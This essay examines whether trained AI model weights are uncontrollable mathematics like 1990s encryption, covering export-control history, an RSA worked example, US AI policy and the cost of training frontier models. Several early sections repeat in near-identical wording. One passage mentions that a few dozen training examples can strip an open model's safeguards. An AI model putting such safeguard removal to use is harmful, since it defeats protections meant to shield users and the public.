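# Are Trained AI Model Weights Uncontrollable Mathematics, Like Encryption Algorithms?

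## The argument that mathematics cannot be banned

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that does arithmetic with them. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). People who oppose government controls on such models often argue that weights are just mathematics, which no government can ban. They usually cite as a precedent the United States' failed attempt in the 1990s to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad.

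### Weights, training and access

Training sets a model's weights. A developer starts with more or less random numbers, runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The developer repeats this a very large number of times. The computation is usually measured in FLOP. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) defines a FLOP as one basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes about 10^26 FLOP or more. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many.

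Running a trained model is much cheaper than training one. The weights stay fixed, and the computer only applies them to a new input. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, stresses this difference in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He adds that costs have fallen most steeply for running finished models, while the hardware for advanced training remains concentrated in a few places. A country may therefore be able to run somebody else's model cheaply without being able to train its own.

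Who can run a model depends on who holds its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell hosted access, so customers send requests to the company's computers, often through a programming interface (API), and get answers back. With these closed-weight models, the provider can refuse a request, log it or end the customer's access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines without further help from the developer. Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source because the developer may still keep the training data and code private. Weights can also leak to outsiders without the developer's consent, and a leaked file works as well as a published one.

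### How the slogan arose

In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, on the same export list as fighter jets and missiles, and companies needed an arms export licence to ship software containing it abroad. Activists printed the RSA algorithm, an encryption method that fits in a few lines of code, on T-shirts, so wearing one out of the country was technically an arms export. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, spent three years under criminal investigation after the program spread on the internet. The security company Corgea retold this history in a July 2026 post.

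The T-shirts were a joke based on a real argument. A cipher is a published procedure whose security depends only on keeping the key secret, so a competent programmer in any country can write a working version from the description. Critics concluded that the licensing rules kept nothing from foreign governments and only handicapped American firms. Corgea shortens the argument to "The math is public." The government gave up most of the controls by 2000, and strong encryption now protects ordinary banking, shopping and messaging, so the slogan already had a good record when people began using it in the AI debate.

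### Who has applied it to AI

President Biden prompted this argument on 30 October 2023 with an executive order on AI that set a legal threshold based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The order used a Korean War-era law to require developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill with the same threshold and a second condition, a training cost above $100 million.

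Ben Horowitz co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (September 2024) reported that he objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". He made the argument most fully in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), where he recalled telling a White House official under Biden that "At the core, AI is math," so restricting models meant "outlawing math in some way." He said the official replied that the government could do that and had done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s. In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Colin McCune, who runs government affairs for the firm, said that he was also in the meeting and that Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen have described it truthfully. Horowitz and McCune both work for the firm that was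 lobbying, so their account of the official's words deserves some caution.

Others made the same argument. In an a16z podcast that StationLM transcribed, a speaker from the firm described the Biden order as a step towards "wanting to regulate fundamental math and computing power". In Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, asked readers to imagine what he saw as an absurdity: regulators at the dawn of the microprocessor limiting how fast a chip could run or how large a number it could compute. But US export rules in the 1990s did restrict which countries could buy fast computers without a licence, as measured by the computers' speed of calculation.

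Opponents of this argument mostly replied that nobody had banned anything. The Biden order required reporting. An analysis for a committee of the California Assembly pointed out that SB 1047 "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold", and that the bill asked developers to build shutdown capabilities only for models they controlled. State senator Scott Wiener, its sponsor, defended the threshold as a way to exempt less capable models from the testing requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A better objection to the thresholds came from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, whom ABC News also quoted. She saw "no clear scientific support" for using such counts as a proxy for risk. One can accept her criticism of the measure and still think that the law can regulate arithmetic.

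In *Politicians can't change math*, the programmer and AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) used the slogan for a rather different argument. He noted that anyone who receives a released model can change its weights, and that changing fewer than 0.1% of them can totally change how it behaves. As he read SB 1047, it required developers to assure the state that a model lacked hazardous capabilities even after someone had altered up to a quarter of its weights. He argued that no developer could honestly give that assurance about a model that anyone could edit, so none could both publish weights and comply.

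This seems right, and later experience with stripping the safeguards from open models supports it, but it does not show that weights are uncontrollable. Howard feared that the law *would* work, and that developers would stop publishing and leave the public with services such as OpenAI's. He also thought governments could regulate what people do with AI, or hold developers responsible for models that nobody has altered. The a16z staff likewise say they want lawmakers to regulate harmful use and leave development alone, and Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, criticised SB 1047, in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, for "regulating AI technology instead of AI applications". These are opinions about what the law should regulate, which the slogan presents as claims about what it can regulate.

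By the summer of 2026 the argument had shifted its emphasis from models being arithmetic to models being copied. In June the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted them three weeks later. The security firm LMG Security (2026) concluded that "the model, like the math before it, is already global". Taken literally, this was false of those two models, whose weights Anthropic had not published. It may have been true of some models with comparable skills, but that claim needs its own evidence. Corgea drew the same parallel with 1990s encryption but conceded that "A model isn't public math", since a company that serves a model from its own computers is a chokepoint.

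In July the dispute turned to Chinese open-weight models, which some US officials wanted to restrict. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told the administration that restrictions "wouldn't stop their proliferation", according to The Week's digest *AI*. More than twenty larger companies, including Microsoft, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues for open models on grounds of competition. GZERO Media noted that Nvidia and Microsoft benefit when open models raise demand for chips and cloud computing.

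### The argument in steps

Few of these people lay their reasoning out in full. Put together from what they say, it goes something like this:

1. Weights are only numbers, and running a model is only operations on numbers, so weights are mathematics.
2. Once people know a piece of mathematics, anyone can rebuild it.
3. Nobody can control what anyone can rebuild or copy.
4. So nobody can control weights.

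Step 1 is true, and even advocates of regulation accept it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute and supported SB 1047, told ABC News that models are "just multiplying big tables of numbers together". But step 1 implies nothing about whether weights can be controlled. A banknote scan good enough to print from, a piece of malware and a stolen chemical formula saved on a computer are all stored as numbers too, yet governments still act against counterfeiters, hackers and thieves of trade secrets. If step 1 were enough to put weights beyond control, it would do the same for everything a computer can store.

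I suspect the step seems stronger than it is because "mathematics" changes its meaning on the way to step 2. The mathematics of a cipher is a method that someone in another country can look up, check and use in an afternoon. Much of the method for training a model is mathematics in that sense too, and researchers have published it widely. The weights of a particular model are the result of carrying out that method, at great expense, on particular data. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing its 2.8 trillion weights, just as someone can know how to survey a country without having a map of it. So step 2 holds for the method, but it holds for the weights only if the people who know the method can also afford to repeat the work, or something close enough to it.

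## The argument that mathematics cannot be banned

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large file of numbers and a program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). People who oppose government controls on such models often argue that weights are just mathematics and that no government can ban mathematics. As a precedent, they usually cite the United States' failed attempt in the 1990s to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad.

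### Weights, training and access

Training sets the weights. A developer starts with roughly random numbers, runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The developer repeats this a very large number of times. The usual measure of the work is the FLOP, which *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) defines as one basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Recent frontier models (the most capable of their time) take about 10^26 FLOP or more to train. A laptop that managed a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that.

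Running a model is much cheaper than training one, because the weights stay fixed and the computer only applies them to a new input. Citing Stanford's AI Index, Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He adds that costs have fallen most steeply for running finished models, while the hardware for advanced training remains concentrated in a few places. Being able to run somebody else's model cheaply doesn't mean a country knows how to train its own.

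Who can run a model depends on who holds its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell hosted access. Customers send requests to the company's computers, often through a programming interface (API), and get answers back. The provider of such a closed-weight model can refuse a request, log it or end the customer's access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, alter them and run the model on their own machines without further help from the developer. Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source, since a developer can publish the weights and still keep the training data and code private. Weights can also leak to outsiders without the developer's consent, and a leaked file works as well as a published one.

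### How the slogan arose

A July 2026 post by the security company Corgea retells how the US government classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s. Encryption was on the same export list as fighter jets and missiles, and companies needed an arms export licence to ship software containing it abroad. Activists printed the RSA encryption algorithm, which fits in a few lines of code, on T-shirts, so that wearing one through an airport was technically an arms export. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, was under criminal investigation for three years after the program appeared on the internet.

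The joke on the T-shirts rested on an argument. A cipher is a published procedure whose security depends only on keeping the key secret, so a competent programmer in any country can write a working version from the description. Critics concluded that the licensing rules kept nothing from foreign governments and only handicapped American firms. Corgea summarizes the argument as "The math is public." The government had given up most of the controls by 2000, and strong encryption now protects ordinary banking, shopping and messaging. The slogan therefore already had a good record when people began using it in the AI debate.

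### Who has applied it to AI

The argument responds to politicians' efforts to regulate AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used a Korean War-era law to require developers to tell the government about any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill with the same threshold and a second condition, a training cost above $100 million.

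Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do", according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (September 2024). He made the argument most fully in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), where he recalled telling a Biden White House official, "At the core, AI is math," and that restricting models therefore meant "outlawing math in some way." By his account, the official answered that the government could do that and had done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s. Colin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, said in the firm's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that he was also in the meeting and that Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen have described it truthfully. Both witnesses work for the firm that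 was lobbying, so their account of the official's words deserves some caution.

Others made the same argument. In an a16z podcast that StationLM transcribed, one speaker described the Biden order as a nod towards "wanting to regulate fundamental math and computing power". In Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, asked readers to imagine regulators at the dawn of the microprocessor limiting how fast a chip could run or how large a number it could compute. He meant this to sound absurd, but US export rules in the 1990s did restrict which countries could buy fast computers without a licence, and regulators ranked the computers by calculation speed.

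The other side mostly replied that nobody had banned anything. The Biden order created a duty to report. An analysis for a committee of the California Assembly noted that SB 1047 "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold", and that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for models they controlled. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, defended the threshold as a way to exempt less capable models from safety testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A better objection to the thresholds came from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, whom ABC News also quoted. She saw "no clear scientific support" for using compute counts as a proxy for risk. One can accept her criticism of the measure without thinking that the law cannot regulate arithmetic.

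*Politicians can't change math* (2024), by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, echoes the slogan in its title but makes a rather different argument. Anyone who receives a released model can change its weights, and changing fewer than 0.1% of them can totally change how the model behaves. As Howard read SB 1047, it required developers to assure the state that a model lacked hazardous capabilities even after someone had altered up to a quarter of the weights. He argued that no developer could honestly give that assurance about a file that strangers were free to edit, so none could both publish weights and comply.

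Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can strip a model of its safeguards in minutes, but this does not show that weights are uncontrollable. Howard feared that the law would work, and that developers would stop publishing and leave the public with services such as OpenAI's. He also thought governments could regulate what people do with AI, or hold developers responsible for models that nobody has altered. The a16z staff likewise want lawmakers to regulate harmful use and leave development alone, and Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, criticised SB 1047, in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, for "regulating AI technology instead of AI applications". The slogan turns these opinions about where rules should apply into claims about where they can apply.

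By the summer of 2026 the emphasis had moved from arithmetic to copying. In June the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted them three weeks later. The security firm LMG Security (2026) concluded that "the model, like the math before it, is already global". Taken literally, this was false of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose weights Anthropic had not published. It may have been true of some models with comparable skills, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Corgea drew the same parallel with the 1990s but conceded that "A model isn't public math", because a company that serves a model from its own computers is a real chokepoint.

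In July the dispute turned to Chinese open-weight models, which some US officials were considering restricting. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies wrote to the administration that restrictions "wouldn't stop their proliferation", according to The Week's digest *AI*. More than twenty companies, including Microsoft, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues for open models largely on grounds of competition. GZERO Media noted that Nvidia and Microsoft benefit when open models raise demand for chips and cloud computing.

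### The argument in steps

Few of these people lay their reasoning out in full. Put together from what they say, it goes something like this:

1. Weights are only numbers, and running a model is only operations on numbers, so weights are mathematics.
2. Once people know a piece of mathematics, anyone can rebuild it.
3. Nobody can control what anyone can rebuild or copy.
4. So nobody can control weights.

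Step 1 is true, and people on both sides of the debate accept it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute and supported SB 1047, told ABC News that models are mostly "just multiplying big tables of numbers together". But step 1 implies nothing about whether weights can be controlled. A scan of a banknote that is good enough to print from is a file, and therefore a long number. So is a piece of malware, or a stolen chemical formula stored on a computer. Governments still act against counterfeiters, hackers and thieves of trade secrets, and no court would accept the defence that the contraband consisted of digits. If step 1 were enough to put weights beyond control, it would do the same for everything a computer can store.

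The step probably seems stronger than it is because "mathematics" has changed its meaning by step 2. The mathematics of a cipher is a method that people in other countries can look up, check and use. Much of the method for training a model is also mathematics in that sense, and researchers have published it widely. The weights of a particular model are the result of carrying out that method, at great expense, on particular data. Knowing how to train a model does not give anyone the 2.8 trillion numbers, just as knowing how to survey a country does not give anyone the map. So step 2 holds for the method, but it holds for the weights only if people who know the method can also afford to repeat the work, or something close to it.

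### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

Step 3 also has a problem in the phrase "rebuild or copy", because rebuilding and copying are different things, and people often mix in a third, legal meaning.

Weights might be uncontrollable because outsiders can rebuild them from public knowledge, without access to the original. If they can, guarding the original is pointless, as it was for ciphers. Whether they can rebuild a given model depends on the reproduction cost, which is what someone without the original must spend to obtain an equivalent working copy. Gomes opposes restrictions on open weights, yet he writes that the vast majority of nations and organisations cannot train frontier models. A few can, and costs may fall, so how uncontrollable a model is depends on who is trying to rebuild it and when. A control that two or three rich rivals can get around within a year may still work against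 everybody else.

Weights might also be uncontrollable because copying them costs almost nothing. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls them "infinitely replicable at nearly zero marginal cost". MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes and disagrees with the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread "globally in minutes". This is hard to dispute for published weights, but outsiders can't copy a closed model's weights unless somebody steals them or the developer releases them.

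In his remarks on the atomic bomb, Horowitz blurs the difference between copying a design and working it out independently. He said that classifying nuclear physics achieved nothing because the Russians got the bomb anyway, including the trigger mechanism, "part for part". By his own account, they took the design from the Americans, which is as much a reason to improve security as to give it up.

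Easy copying does not make the law useless either. MacCarthy points out that governments prohibit copyright infringement and child abuse images, which are just as easy to copy, and that a US ban could reach the platforms and cloud companies through which most people would get a forbidden model. He concedes that it could not easily reach users and hosts abroad. A ban would therefore fail if it had to keep a model from a determined foreign laboratory, but it might do quite well if it were meant to keep ordinary companies from using the model.

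In the legal sense, weights are uncontrollable if the law does not let the government restrict them. This sense is independent of the other two. Film studios cannot stop piracy even though the law is on their side, and a government may be able to stop a newspaper's presses without having the right to. Stout argues that published weights are uncontrollable in the legal sense. Export controls, which require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons, generally do not cover software that is already freely public. The emergency-powers statute that a president might use instead exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Both points concern what is already public or counts as informational material, so they do not obviously protect a file that has never left its developer's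 servers.

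## Why anyone can rebuild a published cipher

Outsiders can rebuild a published cipher because its description is complete. RSA, the method on the activists' T-shirts, is short enough to work through by hand with small numbers.

### RSA with small numbers

RSA uses a pair of keys. Anybody may use the public key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. To make a pair, the recipient does four things:

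1. Pick two prime numbers, say 61 and 53, and multiply them to get 3,233.
2. Subtract one from each prime and multiply the results, 60 × 52, to get 3,120.
3. Pick a number that shares no factor with 3,120, say 17.
4. Find the number that, multiplied by 17, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3,120. It is 2,753, because 17 × 2,753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3,120 + 1.

The recipient publishes 3,233 and 17 and keeps 2,753 and the two primes secret.

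Suppose the message is 65, the number computers use for a capital A. The sender raises 65 to the 17th power, divides by 3,233 and keeps the remainder. The sender can do this without writing out 65^17 by squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder each time. 65^2 leaves 992, 65^4 leaves 1,232, 65^8 leaves 1,547 and 65^16 leaves 789. Multiplying 789 by 65 gives 51,285, which leaves 2,790, and the sender transmits 2,790. The recipient raises it to the power 2,753 in the same way, with eleven squarings and four multiplications, and gets 65 back.

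The message always comes back because of a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If a prime p does not divide x, then x raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Scrambling and unscrambling together raise 65 to the power 17 × 2,753 = 46,801, and 46,800 is a multiple of both 60 and 52. So 65^46,800 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 61 or by 53, and the last multiplication by 65 restores the message.

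An eavesdropper who has seen 3,233, 17 and 2,790 still needs 2,753, and the obvious way to get it is to split 3,233 into its prime factors, 61 and 53. That takes seconds here, but real keys commonly use primes of about 300 digits each, and nobody has published a practical way to split their product. Apart from the size of the numbers and a precaution called padding, this example shows the complete method. The programming language Python has the central step built in: `pow(65, 17, 3233)` returns 2790.

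### Checking that the copy is right

Modern ciphers for bulk data are longer, but their workings are just as public. The US government's standard for AES, which protects much of the world's stored and transmitted data, is about fifty pages long, and a plain implementation takes a few hundred lines of code. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed the cipher and won an open international competition with it. The US, which had restricted exports of strong ciphers, adopted a foreign design as its own standard.

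The AES standard also contains test vectors, which are sample keys and messages with the correct encrypted output. It lists the intermediate values too, so a programmer whose output is wrong can find the step that caused the error. A program that reproduces the vectors is almost certainly correct and can exchange encrypted messages with any other correct program. A correctly rebuilt AES works exactly like the original, whereas a model retrained from scratch will at best resemble the first one.

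The export licensing system relied on this property. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's review of US policy, the State Department sent software vendors test data and a random key. If a vendor's product returned the known correct answer, it automatically qualified for lighter controls.

### Only the key is secret

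In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system, so that only the key has to be secret. He reasoned that armies lose equipment and clerks change sides, and it is much easier to issue a new key than to replace a whole system. Later cryptographers added that publishing a cipher lets outsiders look for flaws before an enemy finds them.

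Ciphers that follow Kerckhoffs's principle have no secret design for a government to guard. RSA Data Security kept its RC4 cipher as a trade secret until somebody posted the algorithm on the internet. Netscape went on using RC4 in its web browser, because the secrecy of a customer's messages had never depended on the secrecy of the algorithm. The developer of a closed-weight model is in a very different position, since the secret weights file is the product.

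### How the controls failed on the method

Governments first tried to keep encryption methods secret. Until the 1970s, the National Research Council recounts, the most advanced techniques in the United States were classified and largely confined to military, diplomatic and intelligence use. In Britain, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a system equivalent to RSA in 1973, and GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and in 1977, after a year of failed attempts, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found RSA. Secrecy had delayed public knowledge of the method by about four years. Finding the method was hard, but once one group had published it, everyone else could start from the description.

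By the 1990s the US government had stopped trying to control descriptions of ciphers on paper, which left it defending an odd distinction between printed code and the same code on a disk. In February 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he needed an arms licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department answered in its *Response to CJ request for Applied Cryptography* (1994) that he didn't, because the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a diskette with the same source code on it. In May the department told him that the diskette was a "defense article", and it rejected his two appeals. Government lawyers conceded that a reader might eventually use the printed code to encrypt messages, but argued that a disk was much easier to use.

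Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive put on the munitions list. He also rejected Karn's constitutional claims, an issue on which other courts reached different conclusions. The government was right that a disk was more convenient because it saved typing, but typing was a minor obstacle, and the only one then left between a foreign reader and a working cipher.

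Supporters of PGP, Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program, later set out to rebuild it from a book. MIT Press had published the source code in print, and Michael Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, announced that his students at the University of Bremen had scanned it into about 150 megabytes of images. Text-recognition software was turning the images back into code. Hortmann expected the compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, to catch any mistakes his editing missed. He kept every intermediate file to prove that the code came from a book anyone could buy, not from an illegal download.

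A much larger effort followed in 1997, when the company behind PGP published version 5.0 in twelve volumes with 6,000 pages of code. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, the Norwegian activist Ståle Schumacher and others bought the set and took it to Norway to scan. In *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, a mailing-list contributor called Antonomasia (1997) put the number of volunteer proofreaders at about 80. By August they had a version that compiled, and the code was on a University of Oslo site. Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* noted that it was unclear whether any court had approved this route. An apparently illegal copy was already on a Dutch server, so the volunteers did this work to produce one with a clean legal history.

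PGP's supporters were copying somebody else's program, which is easier than writing one from a description. There is evidence that foreigners could also write their own. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in 29 countries eighteen months earlier. Britain led with 139 and Germany had 104. The newcomers included Estonia, Iceland and Turkey, and Iran was also a producer. At least 167 of the products used one of five strong ciphers, such as Triple DES or the Swiss-designed IDEA.

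Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of this work. The researchers gathered their entries mostly from websites and company literature. A count of products also does not show how many people used them. Still, only a very large bias would change the conclusion, because even if nine-tenths of the 167 products were worthless, a foreign buyer would have had more than a dozen strong ones.

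### What secure use still demanded

A rebuilt cipher may still be unsafe to use. Test vectors check the arithmetic, but not how a program chooses keys, stores them or prepares messages. In the small RSA example, the message 65 always becomes 2,790, so an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is 65 can encrypt 65 with the public key and compare. Larger primes would not prevent this. Real programs do so by padding, which mixes random data into the message before encryption. Even then, a program that tells outsiders whether the padding looked valid may give an attacker enough information to decrypt the message.

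Many encryption products sold in the 1990s had simpler flaws. The National Research Council committee read brochures and manuals for foreign products and found a British one that accepted single-character keys. Another British vendor recommended one master key for a whole organisation, and an Israeli product let users set the minimum key length to zero. The committee regarded these faults as a minimum, since companies don't advertise their programming errors. It did not think that American specialist products were any better on average. A magazine reviewer who was not a cryptographer had opened the "protected" files of four out of eight popular American programs in under two hours. Hoffman and colleagues, who had bought or downloaded some foreign products, also judged foreign and American products comparable in quality.

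Anyone can rebuild a published cipher, but making a good encryption product also takes care and expertise. A determined government or a large company could supply both. The committee observed that major powers already used their own ciphers, which American export rules could not restrict. Most companies, though, did not want to build their own products, so they bought software from vendors with a reputation to protect. Those vendors were mostly American and needed export licences.

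### Where the controls worked for a time

The main restriction was on key length. Mass-market software could be exported under the lighter rules if it used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. The National Research Council committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and could not find one. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, spent eight days trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers before recovering a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted. The following January, an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which could have tried every key in fifteen. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit key would have taken the same machine about 2,700 years.

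Companies shipped weak encryption in the United States too, because about half the sales of American information technology vendors were abroad and two versions cost more to market and support than one. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit keys in North America and offered a 40-bit version for download. Most Americans used the weaker version because downloading it was more convenient. Microsoft got permission to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American buyers could replace, though many would not. Another company told the committee that it had removed all encryption from a product to avoid the licensing process. The FBI testified that export controls might well have slowed sales of encryption products inside the United States, where no law restricted them.

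The government's stated aim was to delay the spread of strong encryption, and the controls had some success. The committee concluded that they had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". Few foreign firms offered encryption built into ordinary office software, and few customers wanted to install a separate program. But the committee noted that Americans also used little encryption, although they could legally buy any strength, so indifference probably explained part of the delay.

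The delay also gave foreign rivals an opening. Hoffman and colleagues cite a federal advisory group's 1998 report on Brokat, a German company that sold stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Brokat won half of the European internet banking market. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that routed traffic from weakened American browsers through its own 128-bit encryption. Controls on vendors' products could keep strong encryption out of ordinary users' default settings, but only until a foreign company saw a profit in supplying it.

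### What changed between 1996 and 2000

The National Research Council committee recommended that the United States encourage wide use of encryption and gradually relax the controls without abolishing them. The government moved in that direction, though unevenly. At the end of 1996 it transferred the licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce allowed exports of 56-bit products for two years, but only for manufacturers that submitted a plan to build products with key recovery, as the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains. Key recovery gives an authorised third party a way to obtain the key. Products that already had it could be exported at any strength after a single review.

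Foreign customers had little reason to want encryption with a spare key, and foreign competitors told them that American products contained back doors for the US government. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would simplify the export rules, and the new regulations followed on 14 January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit encryption products for review before selling them abroad and report on their exports afterwards. The government also kept a licensing process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

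## What it costs to rebuild a frontier model

Unlike the AES standard, even the fullest description of how to train a large model leaves the reader with a long computation to do.

### How training produces the weights

To train a model, engineers first collect text, mostly from the web, remove duplicates and junk, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The engineers also choose an architecture, which determines how many weights the model has and how they combine. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, which greatly reduces the computation.

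Most of the rest is repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error, which a model with a single weight can illustrate. Suppose the model has to guess whether "the cat sat on the" continues with "mat" or "dog", and gives "mat" the probability 1/(1 + e^−w), where w is the weight.

1. Start at w = 0, which gives "mat" a probability of 0.5.
2. Look at the real text, which continues with "mat". The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word, so −ln 0.5, or 0.693.
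3. Work out how the error changes as w changes. For this model the slope is the probability minus 1, which is −0.5.
4. Move w against the slope, here by the full amount, to 0.5. The probability of "mat" is now 0.62 and the error is 0.474.
5. Do it again. The slope is now −0.38, w moves to 0.88, and the probability rises to 0.71.

A real developer does this to billions of weights at once, averaging over many thousands of tokens before each adjustment. Each adjustment depends on the values that earlier ones gave all the other weights, and nobody knows a formula that gives the final weights directly. DeepSeek's chips did something like 3 × 10^24 operations, compared with the fifteen multiplications the recipient had to do in the small RSA example.

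At this point the model can continue a text but is bad at following instructions, so developers begin post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training took only about 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, but this stage has since grown. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, took about 258,000 chip-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

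### From arithmetic to dollars

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active weight per token. Two of them (a multiplication and an addition) go to making the prediction, and roughly four go to working out the slopes. For DeepSeek-V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The cost follows from a formula that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also use:

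cost = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Chips fall short because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Biden order, would cost about $139 million on chips that do 10^15 FLOP a second, run at 40% utilisation and rent for $2 an hour. Each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing in a hundred days would require about 29,000 chips working together.

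The speed is realistic. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of recent years, and the H800, a version for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, both peak at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second in the number format that most developers use. The 40% utilisation is optimistic, as Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the training used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Together those figures imply a utilisation of about 35%.

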